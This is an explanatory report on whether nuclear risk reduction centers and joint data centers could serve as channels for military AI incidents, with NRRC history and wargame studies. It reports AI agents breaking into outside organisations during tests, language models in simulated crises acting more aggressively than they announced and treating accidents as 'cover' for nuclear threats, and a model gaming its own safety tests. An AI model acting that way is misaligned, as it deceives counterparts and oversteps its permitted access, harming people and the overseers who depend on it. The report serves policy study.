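# Risk reduction centers and joint data centers for military AI

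## What are risk reduction centers and joint data centers?

Risk reduction centers and joint data centers are standing arrangements for rival states to exchange information about military events, so that neither mistakes an accident, a test or an exercise for an attack. A risk reduction center is a permanently staffed national office that exchanges agreed types of messages with a counterpart in the rival state over a dedicated link. A joint data center is a single site where staff from both states work side by side and see data that both supply. The United States and the Soviet Union created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) in 1987, one in each country. In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) in Moscow, but it never opened.

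Both agreements mainly concerned missiles. Governments and researchers are now asking whether similar arrangements could work for AI incidents, which are events with serious effects where an AI system malfunctions, is misused or compromised, or acts in a way its operators did not intend. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a "communication channel" for such incidents, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

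### Confidence-building measures

Both kinds of center are confidence-building measures, which are steps, usually voluntary, that states take to make their conduct more predictable to one another without limiting their weapons. Romansky (2025) notes in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* that no definition of the term is universally accepted. Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct line between their leaders in 1963 and on rules for their navies at sea in 1972, but the term entered diplomatic language only with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In that agreement, 35 states undertook to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and allow observers, all on a voluntary basis. Puscas recounts this history in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report for the UN's disarmament research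 institute, and adds that a minority of measures do restrict what armies may do. For example, the Vienna Document of 1999 limits how often a state may hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops.

Confidence-building measures can work between two sides that do not yet like or believe each other. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) required the United States and the Soviet Union each to give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers every year. A Soviet officer who received a notice could check it by watching the bombers on the announced day, whatever he thought of the Americans. If the notices match the flights year after year, an announced flight causes less alarm and an unannounced one stands out. The sender also benefits, because it does not want anyone to respond to its exercise as if it were an attack.

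The two sides also do not need a treaty that limits arms. Confidence-building measures can start small where trust is low and grow into formal rules later, as Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the record of a workshop held by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group. A government that would hesitate to stake its credibility on a treaty may still join a voluntary scheme, partly because the scheme is easier to change or drop. Joining voluntarily can still create duties, however, as it did for the governments that signed the 1987 agreement and then had to send the notifications it listed. Puscas finds that even without such a duty, states come to expect compliance, and that those that abruptly abandon a long-standing practice face stern political reactions.

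Measures that are easy to join are also easy to neglect. Puscas (2022) lists common problems: states carry out only the parts that suit them, deceive others, or change course when their domestic politics change. The measures also don't address the causes of a conflict. Announcing its exercises will not stop a government that has decided to attack, and may even help it. The measures are useful against inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side sees in the other's act an intention that the other's leaders did not have. Shoker and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for crises that leaders or operators make worse by using an AI system badly, and reserve "accident" for a malfunction.

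### Four arrangements

People often use "hotline" for any communication line between rival states, and "data center" for two different things. This section separates four arrangements by who works there, where the data is stored and when the states use them.

| Arrangement | Who staffs it | Where the data sits | When states use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Each state, at its own end | With each state; only the leaders' messages cross | In an emergency, when someone decides to call |
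| Risk reduction centers | Each state, in its own permanent office | With each state; agreed notifications cross | Routinely, before or after defined events |
| Joint data center | Both states, in one place | In that place, from both states' sensors | Around the clock, in near real time |
| Shared computing facility (an idea only) | Both states | On computers that both control | When one side wants to check a model, a log or a claim |

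To illustrate the differences, suppose state A keeps uncrewed vessels in waters that state B also patrols. Software steers the vessels, classifies the ships around them and can fire a gun at anything it classifies as an attacker. One night, without an order from A's leaders, a vessel fires on one of B's patrol boats and kills two of the crew. A's naval headquarters learns of the shooting minutes later through the vessel's data link. B's commanders know that their boat is on fire and that A's vessel shot at it, and they have to decide whether this is the start of a larger attack.

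If the two states have a hotline, A's president can tell B's that nobody ordered the shot and that the other vessels now have instructions to hold fire. The president can do this once word of the shooting arrives, which may be within the hour or not until the next morning. The original 1963 hotline was a telegraph circuit with printers at both ends, not a telephone. According to *Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), a memorandum hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it was "for use in time of emergency", and each government undertook to deliver any message promptly to its own head of government. FAS's *Hotline* records the American view at the time that the two sides should generally reserve it for something like a military crisis that moves too fast for normal consultation. A hotline message has weight because it comes from the person who could have ordered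 an attack, but it contains only what that person knows, and A's president knows very little on the first night.

A pair of risk reduction centers would let A notify B before the shooting as well as after it. The centers exchange notifications, which are messages in an agreed format about defined events, without the need for a call between presidents. If A and B had added uncrewed patrols to the list of events they report, A's center would have told B's weeks earlier which waters the vessels would patrol and from what date, and B's boat might have kept its distance. After the shooting, the duty officer in A's capital could send the time, the position, the type of vessel and the steps taken to stop it, then correct the message as the navy learned more.

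The format does need a place for such an event, and the original NRRC list covered ballistic missile launches. Each side could also choose to send other messages as a display of good will, so a message about the vessel would have been allowed but not required. The summary in the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* also says that the centers do not replace the hotline and have no crisis-management role. A and B would therefore probably use the hotline for the president's assurance and the centers for the details.

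In a joint data center, officers of A and B would already be in the same room when the vessel fired. The model for such a center is JDEC. According to the White House's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Warning Center* (2000), American and Russian personnel would have worked there around the clock, in the first permanent joint operation of the two militaries. Under the *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), each side was to supply processed information from its warning systems, in near real time if possible and without naming the sensor it came from. One of the center's tasks was the "efficient resolution of possible ambiguous situations".

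If the same arrangement were used at sea, A's officer could say within minutes that the navy had ordered all its uncrewed vessels in the area to stop, and B's officer could watch them stop on the screen. The hotline and the paired offices do not let B check A's claim in this way. However, A would have to show B where its vessels are at all times. A state gives away less by sharing news of a missile launch, because a launch is already hard to hide.

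The states would use the shared computing facility last, days or weeks after the event. It consists of computers that both states control and could use to check a model, a log or a claim. A would bring the vessel's log and a copy of its software. Technicians from both sides would run the recorded sensor data through the software to see whether it fires again without an order. A could then tell B what it believes caused the event and offer B some way to test that explanation.

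Nobody has built such a facility. The closest published idea is in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns hardware that would let one party verify claims about what another party's AI chips have computed. The paper argues that if data centers routinely kept verifiable records of their work, a state could use them to support a claim about a particular incident, such as a model's attempt to game its own safety tests. That incident would occur in training or testing, not in the use of a weapon like the vessel's gun, and B would also have to believe that the vessel's log is authentic. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a rival who helps develop a verification tool could hide a backdoor in it and use it to feign compliance.

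### Two meanings of "data center"

The "data" in the Joint Data Exchange Center were warning data, which duty officers in Moscow were to use to see whether a missile was on its way, and where to. Computers would have been only office equipment there. Today most readers will take "data center" to mean a building full of computers, and writing about AI nearly always uses the term that way. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, inspectors visit data centers to find out what computing power a rival has and what it is doing with it. They might install cameras to make sure nobody tampers with the chips or removes them, or check the building's design for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared machines. Because "data center" can have either meaning, this report calls jointly controlled computers a "shared computing facility".

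### What the other side can see

The JDEC memorandum lists what each state was to report when it detected a ballistic missile: the time of launch, the launch area, the general class of missile, its direction, and the area and time of impact. These are all physical quantities, and the other side's satellites and radars can independently measure at least some of them. A state that gave false figures would have a good chance of being caught within minutes, so the exchange could work between governments that distrusted each other.

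B's sensors also record the uncrewed vessel's track and the moment it fired, but they cannot show why. The software may have mistaken the patrol boat for an attacker, a local officer may have set the rules for firing too loosely, an intruder may have taken control of the vessel, or A's admiral may have ordered the shot. B's sensors would record the same shot in each case. Shoker and colleagues argue more generally that when people and AI systems work as a team, it becomes hard to tell whether the AI caused an escalation and whether anyone intended it.

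Radar does not show intentions either, since a missile launched by mistake flies exactly like one launched on orders. This makes the difference smaller than it first appears. But in the ordinary business of the nuclear arrangements, the flight path was mostly enough to tell whether a launch was an attack. A test missile headed for an empty stretch of ocean is not an attack, whatever the reason for the launch. With the vessel, the harm is already done when the first message goes out, and B only wants to know the reason. A also could not have given advance notice, as states can for missile tests and exercises, because malfunctions are not planned.

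A itself may not know the reason. Romansky describes AI systems as often "black boxes" even to their developers, who cannot say how the system arrived at an output. A might therefore blame a faulty classifier in its first notification, in good faith, and its navy might find an intrusion a week later. B would then have two different explanations from the same office and no way to tell whether the second was an honest correction or a lie.

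It is also unclear whether the shooting belongs in an AI channel. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, count an event as an AI incident only if it endangers life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response", and one burning patrol boat may fall short of that. They would house the channel in civilian agencies and leave clearly adversarial acts by a state to other mechanisms, a distinction that is hard to apply here because the two sides dispute whether the shooting was adversarial. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would instead adapt the existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world. A and B would have to agree on which channel to use before such an incident, so that A's duty officer knows where to send the message and B's knows to expect it.

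## How could military AI lead rivals to misread each other?

When A's uncrewed vessel fired on the patrol boat, B's commanders knew what had happened but not whether anyone had ordered it. Military AI can cause other misreadings. A government can order an attack and blame the software, automated systems on two sides can trigger each other, and software that tracks a rival's movements can get them wrong. An AI agent, a program that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step, can also break into a network and leave its owner unsure who sent it. Most of the evidence on how rivals would respond comes from games played by people or by language models.

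### Malfunctions and false excuses

An act that nobody ordered can start a conflict even if everyone responds sensibly. Suppose an AI-controlled vessel from country A fires on country B's forces without orders. A's leaders say nothing at first because they have not heard about it. B's commanders know that navies normally fire on orders, so they prepare for a second attack and move aircraft towards A's coast. A's leaders, who ordered nothing, see the aircraft and conclude that B is using some incident as a pretext to attack. Each government now has evidence that the other is hostile, although neither wanted a fight.

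B cannot settle the matter by looking more closely at the vessel. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, a grant-maker's notes from a 2023 workshop, points out that an autonomous craft differs from a remotely piloted one only in its software, which a rival cannot verify from a distance. Many remotely piloted craft may also switch to autonomous operation if they lose contact with their operators. Even if A had truthfully told B that people steer its vessels, B could not rule out that the software had fired while contact was lost.

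A can also use the same uncertainty as an excuse. A government that wants to test B's defences can order the attack, wait for the protest and then report a faulty classifier. If B believes the report, A faces few consequences and can attack again. Otherwise, B may retaliate, and it will probably also disbelieve A the next time a classifier really fails. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) note in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. But to use the excuse, A has to admit that it cannot control its own weapons, and after two or three such "malfunctions" B will ask why A has not withdrawn them.

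### Automated systems on both sides

If both sides automate their patrols, they can clash without any malfunction. Suppose A's vessel turns towards one of B's uncrewed aircraft to identify it. B's software treats the close approach as hostile and switches on a targeting radar. A's software treats the radar as preparation for an attack and fires. Both systems have followed the rules their own navies wrote, and the officers learn of the exchange only when it is over. A message between the capitals would come too late to prevent the first shot, but it might prevent further firing.

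Founders Pledge reports that the 2014 understandings between the United States and China on encounters at sea define "military vessel" in a way that seems to exclude uncrewed vessels. The two navies therefore lack an agreed standard for how close an uncrewed vessel may come before the other side should worry.

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to study such a conflict for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players represented China, the United States and American allies, all of which had large numbers of autonomous systems. According to RAND's summary, the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. A move-by-move account published in December 2020 by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, shows two other causes more clearly.

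In a wargame, China's AI decision-support system directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side could not see the point of the move. After the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died, which may be why the attacks seemed low-risk to the Chinese side. Its opponents found them unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets near the Senkaku Islands. The fleets withdrew, and the game ended. The American side said it would otherwise have considered striking China's aircraft carriers.

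The players misread the purpose of an AI-directed order, and they disagreed about what it means to destroy a machine. Neither problem depended much on speed. States could discuss in peacetime how they would respond to an attack on an uncrewed ship.

Players in the game also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. During a joint exercise, for example, Japan and the United States set the missile defences on their warships to full autonomy, and China only watched. Outside a game, a rival would probably miss such a signal because it cannot see the autonomy setting.

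According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND concluded from a wargame that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines face the enemy, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. RAND calls its report exploratory, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation warns that a wargame's outcome depends on who plays it. The players in 2020 also had to imagine forces that neither China nor the United States had yet deployed on a large scale.

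In a 2023 exercise at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, different groups worked out how a crisis might go depending on which confidence-building measures were already in place. The scenario, as Founders Pledge describes it, is set in 2030, when Chinese live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands meet an American force and both sides have many autonomous craft in the area. Breaking Defense reports that expert players in a game CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, advised the United States and its allies to adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refuses them, or accepts them and then breaks them. This is the players' judgment rather than a measured effect, but it is plausible because a navy that keeps its own machines at a distance will have fewer accidents.

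### Decision aids that misreport the rival

A decision aid can make routine activity look like preparation for an attack. Suppose B's software combines satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages, and mislabels a column of A's trucks as mobile missile launchers leaving their base. The duty officer sees the label and a confidence score, and passes them on. By the time the information reaches B's defence minister, it has become a report that A is preparing to launch. B disperses its own launchers as a precaution, and A sees them on the road.

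Warning officers can misread a launch without AI, as Russia's did with a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. AI gives them less time to catch the mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting that the American military used its Maven Smart System in the war against Iran to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes, which once took hours or days.

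Whether an officer catches the mistake depends partly on how much he trusts the software. "Automation bias" means relying on it too much, either by acting on bad advice or by failing to act because no alert came. The opposite, "algorithm aversion", means rejecting advice that should have been taken. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A more reliable aid may therefore leave officers less prepared for its rare failures.

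In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target identification task. Each cadet identified the target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same experiment earlier. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, which suggests that training can reduce the danger.

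The evidence is modest, as the researchers acknowledge. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey for a little course credit, and 293 of the 529 invited did not complete it. They were not under fire, and they had to identify an object, which is easier than judging what a rival government intends to do with it.

### Cyber operations without a clear sponsor

When an AI agent breaks into a network, the victim must also work out who is responsible. Suppose B's defence ministry discovers an intruder in its network and traces the traffic to servers in A. A's intelligence service may have sent the agent, a company in A may have lost control of it during a test, criminals may have rented the servers, or a third state may want B to blame A. B cannot safely wait for an answer, because the intruder might be preparing to shut the network down. If B strikes back at the servers and A had nothing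 to do with the intrusion, A sees an unprovoked attack. Strategists call it "catalytic" escalation when a third party draws two rivals into a conflict, and an essay in War on the Rocks lists it among the paths to nuclear conflict that the digital age opens.

AI agents have already entered other organisations' systems without orders. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI's agents also probed American government sites that summer, though probing falls short of breaking in. None of these reports describes a military agent inside a rival state's network. But an agent that leaves a test and reaches an outside organisation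 over the internet could also reach one in another country. A foreign ministry that found such an agent in its network would have little reason to first suspect a laboratory accident.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary states to see how they handle a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, simulated eight nations interacting over 14 turns, each representing a day. One model played all eight nations in each run, and each nation could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios with ten runs each.

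They sorted the actions into six categories of increasing severity and gave category $x$ a score of $2^x - 4$. De-escalation scores −2, a neutral action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear attack 60. A nation that makes one violent attack and one peace offer in the same turn scores 26.

No model's average score fell by a statistically significant amount over the 14 turns in any scenario. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and about 0.2% of its actions were nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched no nuclear attacks in any scenario. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time.

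Sudden jumps in the escalation score matter more for the risk of misreading than the averages do. In some runs the score rose by more than half in a single turn. Rivera and colleagues could not find a pattern that would have predicted these jumps, even though they had the full record of every run, including the models' private reasoning. A rival state would have much less information with which to predict them.

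*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and built accidents into the game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the player whose action had changed knew it was an accident, so the opponent was in the same position as B after the shooting.

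Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Two games ended when an accident turned a choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. In one, GPT-5.2 had proposed in its written reasoning tactical nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets" in the disputed area. The opponent received a full nuclear attack, with no indication that GPT-5.2 had intended a more limited one. The game ended there, so it is unknown whether the opponent would have believed an explanation.

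In other games, the models' reasoning included ways to benefit from an accident. Claude's included the idea that an accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat, and Gemini's included a proposal to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had created. Here a state lets its rival believe that a real malfunction was deliberate, which is the reverse of the false excuse. A risk reduction center would not help in that case, because the side that had the accident does not want to report it.

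The announcements also matter for confidence-building, which relies on a record of honest messages. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, its actions went further than announced in 70% of cases. Opponents did not adjust, although they could see the record. A government that has announced its exercises honestly for years might similarly mislead its rival once the stakes rise. A game between language models is only weak evidence that it would.

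Payne's best-known finding is that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London's press summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), instead uses the figure for nuclear threats. The paper gives 95% for both, so the summary describes the milder finding. All-out nuclear war happened in only three cases, two of them through the accidents with GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

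The models themselves may not be the reason. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players handle a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again when one side had new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side also had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson cannot say which difference mattered.

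Payne's results partly support the idea that the set-up matters. GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in games without a deadline and used them in every game with one, but Claude escalated to similarly high levels in both. Escalation seems to depend on both the model and its instructions. If so, B could know which model advises A's leaders and still predict its advice badly, because B would not know what goals A has given it.

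A simulated rival could also mislead the people who practise against it. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) evaluated an AI system playing the opposing state in a NATO crisis game set in the Arctic. If such a system escalates more readily than the real government would, officers who train with it may overestimate how likely that government is to attack.

### From simulated crises to real ones

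Comparing models with people is one way to check such results. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), a study by Lamparth and colleagues, put 107 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and compared their choices with those simulated by models. In the scenario, a new autonomous weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. An early version of the study reports considerable agreement between the experts and the models, but Payne cites the study as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive. Both descriptions can be true if models agree with people on most decisions but differ on the most dangerous ones, in which case the overall agreement is not very reassuring.

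Even if models matched human players perfectly, that would not show what happens in a real crisis. League and Dawson point out that no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so there is no real case against which to calibrate the highest levels of escalation. Human players know that they will go home afterwards, and wargames push them to act when a real government might wait. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack any equivalent.

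Running a model a thousand times can measure its tendencies precisely but cannot show whether a government shares them. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. A model trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy might similarly make nuclear threats regardless of the situation.

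The simulations also leave out much of what happens between an incident and a decision. In Rivera and colleagues' game, every action took effect immediately. Real governments must work out what happened, consult allies and get orders to their forces, which creates more chances for error but also more time for someone to object. Payne varied the models and scenarios but did not vary the means each side had to explain an accident, so the games cannot show whether a channel between the two sides would have prevented a war.

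The games are better at showing how a misunderstanding can arise than at estimating how likely a war is. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that when people play a wargame only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why they reach their decisions. RAND's game, for example, revealed a disagreement about attacks on uncrewed ships that real navies might share.

### Evidence that AI changes little

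Some evidence suggests that military AI makes less difference to a crisis than these scenarios imply. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a randomised trial of crisis games with human players, varying how far a rival great power had adopted AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on strategy, and that players generally tried to combine several instruments of power whatever the rival's level of AI. However, the trial did not test how people respond when a rival's AI appears to attack them.

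In March 2024, Shoker and colleagues observed that reported uses of autonomous weapons in the war in Ukraine did not appear to provoke more retaliation or escalation than remotely piloted drones did. They added that the comparison is difficult because nobody agrees on what counts as autonomous and because drone strikes often lead to retaliation anyway. Their observation covers only the first two years of the full-scale war, so it excludes systems that armies have fielded since.

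There is also reason to expect no difference in Ukraine. Soldiers under attack usually cannot tell whether a pilot or a program is steering the drone, so they have no basis for reacting differently. They also do not need to ask whether the enemy meant to attack, because the two countries are already at war. By contrast, A and B were at peace when the vessel fired, and B's response depended on whether the attack was intentional.

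## How do the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers work?

The NRRCs in Washington and Moscow have exchanged notifications since 1988, through the end of the Soviet Union and the war in Ukraine. Most of the messages report routine events, such as a missile test, a bomber flight or an inspection. Nobody designed the centers to explain an attack after the fact, so they would have been a poor place to settle why A's vessel fired. But they show that two rivals can keep sending each other facts they have agreed to share for decades, which an office for AI would also have to do.

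### From crisis centers to message offices

The idea came from two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, who proposed "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow in 1982, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). The centers would exchange information about missile launches, nuclear accidents and incidents at sea, in normal times and in a crisis.

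The senators' working group published a broader plan in 1983. Under the plan, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) recount in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, staff would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. The two sides would also stay in touch during an act of nuclear terrorism and discuss their nuclear doctrines and forces. In a bolder version, Americans and Soviets would staff a crisis center together.

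Three incidents in late 1983 strengthened the case for the centers. In September Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and later that month the Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles. One officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. In November the Soviet military raised its readiness because it thought a NATO nuclear exercise, Able Archer, might be preparation for a real strike. In 1984 Nunn and Warner sponsored a Senate resolution that urged President Reagan to negotiate on the centers.

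Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in November 1985 to have experts study the idea. The two governments signed an agreement creating the centers on 15 September 1987, but gave them a much narrower task than the working group had wanted. The centers would transmit notifications that other agreements required, but would not discuss doctrine or manage a crisis.

Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had cut the plan down to keep Congress from influencing the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov instead cite CIA reports on the talks, according to which the American delegation suggested several roles for the centers, including giving notice of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on nuclear matters only. Soviet insistence explains why the centers began with a short list of subjects, but it does not fully explain why they lost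 their role in a crisis. The commentators may have been partly right about that.

Some of the plan's supporters had expected modest results. Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon, both members of the working group, wrote in 1986 that most of the centers' work would be technical and take place before a crisis. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences report also suggested that the centers might be better at avoiding crises than at managing them.

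The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* reproduces the agreement's seven articles along with two technical protocols. Each government sets up and controls a center in its own capital and staffs it as it sees fit. The two sides can change the list of notifications whenever they reach a relevant new agreement, and their representatives meet at least once a year. The agreement has no end date, but either side can leave with 12 months' notice.

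### The launch notification agreement

The centers' simplest task is to announce missile tests. Both countries fire long-range missiles to test them and train crews, and a launch can look threatening until its course is clear. Maloney (2024), in *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China*, describes a Soviet test of four submarine-launched missiles in 1980. The American warning system projected that one was heading towards the United States, and officials held an emergency conference to assess the threat. Maloney cites estimates that the system would have about two minutes to determine whether an attack is real or serious enough to advise the president on a nuclear response.

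Earlier agreements covered only some launches. A 1971 agreement required each side to announce a launch only if the missile would fly beyond its own territory toward the other side. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea relied on public warnings to pilots and sailors. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles) explains that such a warning closes an area but need not identify the danger there.

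By 1988 the two sides had drafted very similar rules on launch notices for START, a treaty to reduce their strategic weapons, but the treaty itself was far from finished. In mid-May the United States proposed agreeing on the launch rules separately, according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). The foreign ministers signed the resulting agreement on 31 May, three years before START was ready. The separate agreement saved time and meant that the notices would not depend on any arms treaty.

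The agreement requires notice of every ICBM and SLBM launch at least 24 hours in advance, with the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. For a submarine launch, the state can name a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean as the launch area, so the notice hardly helps anyone find the submarine. The sender must give coordinates for the impact area but decides how large the area is. Each notification is valid for four days from the planned launch date. The sender does not need to send another message if it cancels the launch or postpones it within those four days.

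These rules require just enough information to recognise a test. A warning crew with a notice can compare the launch it sees with the one it expected, but the notice doesn't show how well the missile works. START later required more information, such as the radio frequencies on which the missile would transmit its test data.

### One message from start to finish

If the United States plans to test an intercontinental missile over the Pacific, for example, the agency responsible for the test writes the notification and sends it to the American center. The center's staff check the notification, as the U.S. Department of State's *NRRC Watch Center* describes, but do not decide what to disclose.

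The draft follows a format agreed by both governments, with standard wording and a fixed place for each piece of information. The writer fills in the date, the launch area and the coordinates of the impact area. A watch officer proofreads the draft and checks that it has the right format and meets the terms of the agreement. Other staff review it, and the center transmits it by the deadline that the agency or the agreement has set, in this case 24 hours before the launch.

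The center in Washington sends its messages in English, the center in Moscow sends its messages in Russian, and the receiving center translates them. Neither side has to trust the other's translators, and if the two sides disagree about a word, the sender's wording remains the reference. The fixed format makes the messages simple enough for a computer to do some of the translation.

In the early years, the centers sent messages by fax, using machines of the same make and model. The 1987 protocol provided for two satellite circuits, one through the international Intelsat system and one through the Soviet Statsionar system, each able to carry 4,800 bits per second. Devices at each end encrypted the messages with random data from floppy disks, and each government delivered its keys to the other through its embassy. The two sides later replaced the fax with scanned files. By 2023, according to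 TIME, the lines to Russia ran over satellites and undersea cables, and the American center had two backup sites.

The protocol provides an "orderwire", an encrypted text line on which the operators coordinate a transmission before it starts, with a printer at each end to keep a record. The Russian operator can therefore expect the notification and presumably reports any page that fails to arrive, although the protocol does not specify a formal receipt for each message. Human operators at the centers also test the connection every two hours, so they should discover a broken line before anyone needs it in an emergency.

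A notification from Moscow takes the same route in reverse. A watch officer in Washington translates it and sends it to the relevant agencies through the State Department's message system and other government networks. Many messages arrive, so the officers deal with the urgent ones first. If there is no time for a written translation, they telephone the military and intelligence agencies, on a secure line if necessary.

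A launch notice helps only once it reaches the people who watch for missiles. Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko said in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) that advance notice lets warning crews assess a launch beforehand and simply track it, which makes them less likely to mistake it for an attack.

### Staff, agreements and traffic

The American center belongs to the State Department. Its staff work in three eight-hour shifts, and an officer qualified in Russian must always be on duty. The Ministry of Defence's directorate for treaty compliance runs the Russian center. A launch notice therefore reaches the Russian military directly, but in Washington diplomats receive it and have to pass it on.

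In 1988 the centers served two main agreements, the launch notification agreement and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. By the end of that year they had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages, nearly all about the INF Treaty. By 2012 the American center served 13 agreements and corresponded with more than 55 governments. It still served 13 agreements in 2023, and had changed its name to the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center.

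Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained yearly figures from the center's director, Jody Daniel. The table combines incoming and outgoing notifications for all the center's partners. The total includes smaller categories that the table leaves out.

| Notifications under | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 2,368 | 2,120 | 1,704 | 2,073 |
| Vienna Document | 1,918 | 1,124 | 1,276 | 1,597 |
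| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | 1,024 | 957 | 925 | 899 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 1,004 | 578 | none | none |
| Hague Code of Conduct | 44 | 131 | 132 | 180 |
| Service and miscellaneous messages | 13 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Total (rounded) | 6,600 | 5,100 | 4,200 | 5,000 |

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, accounted for about two-fifths of the traffic in 2022. Much of the rest came from European agreements with many members. Messages outside any agreement are very rare. From 2017 to 2022, the service and miscellaneous category, which includes maintenance, contained 76 of more than 33,000 messages. This count evidently excludes the routine line tests, because a test every two hours would add more than 4,000 messages a year.

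### Multilateral versions

The same center can serve many partners at once. In 1991 the American center became the United States' connection to the communications network of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which members use to exchange notifications about troops, exercises and inspections. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 arrangement against the spread of ballistic missiles, the American center simply emails its launch notices to a contact point in Vienna. It sent the first in May 2010, a day before the space shuttle Atlantis took off. Russia had sent such notices for years but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States and others did not do the same, as Arab News reported.

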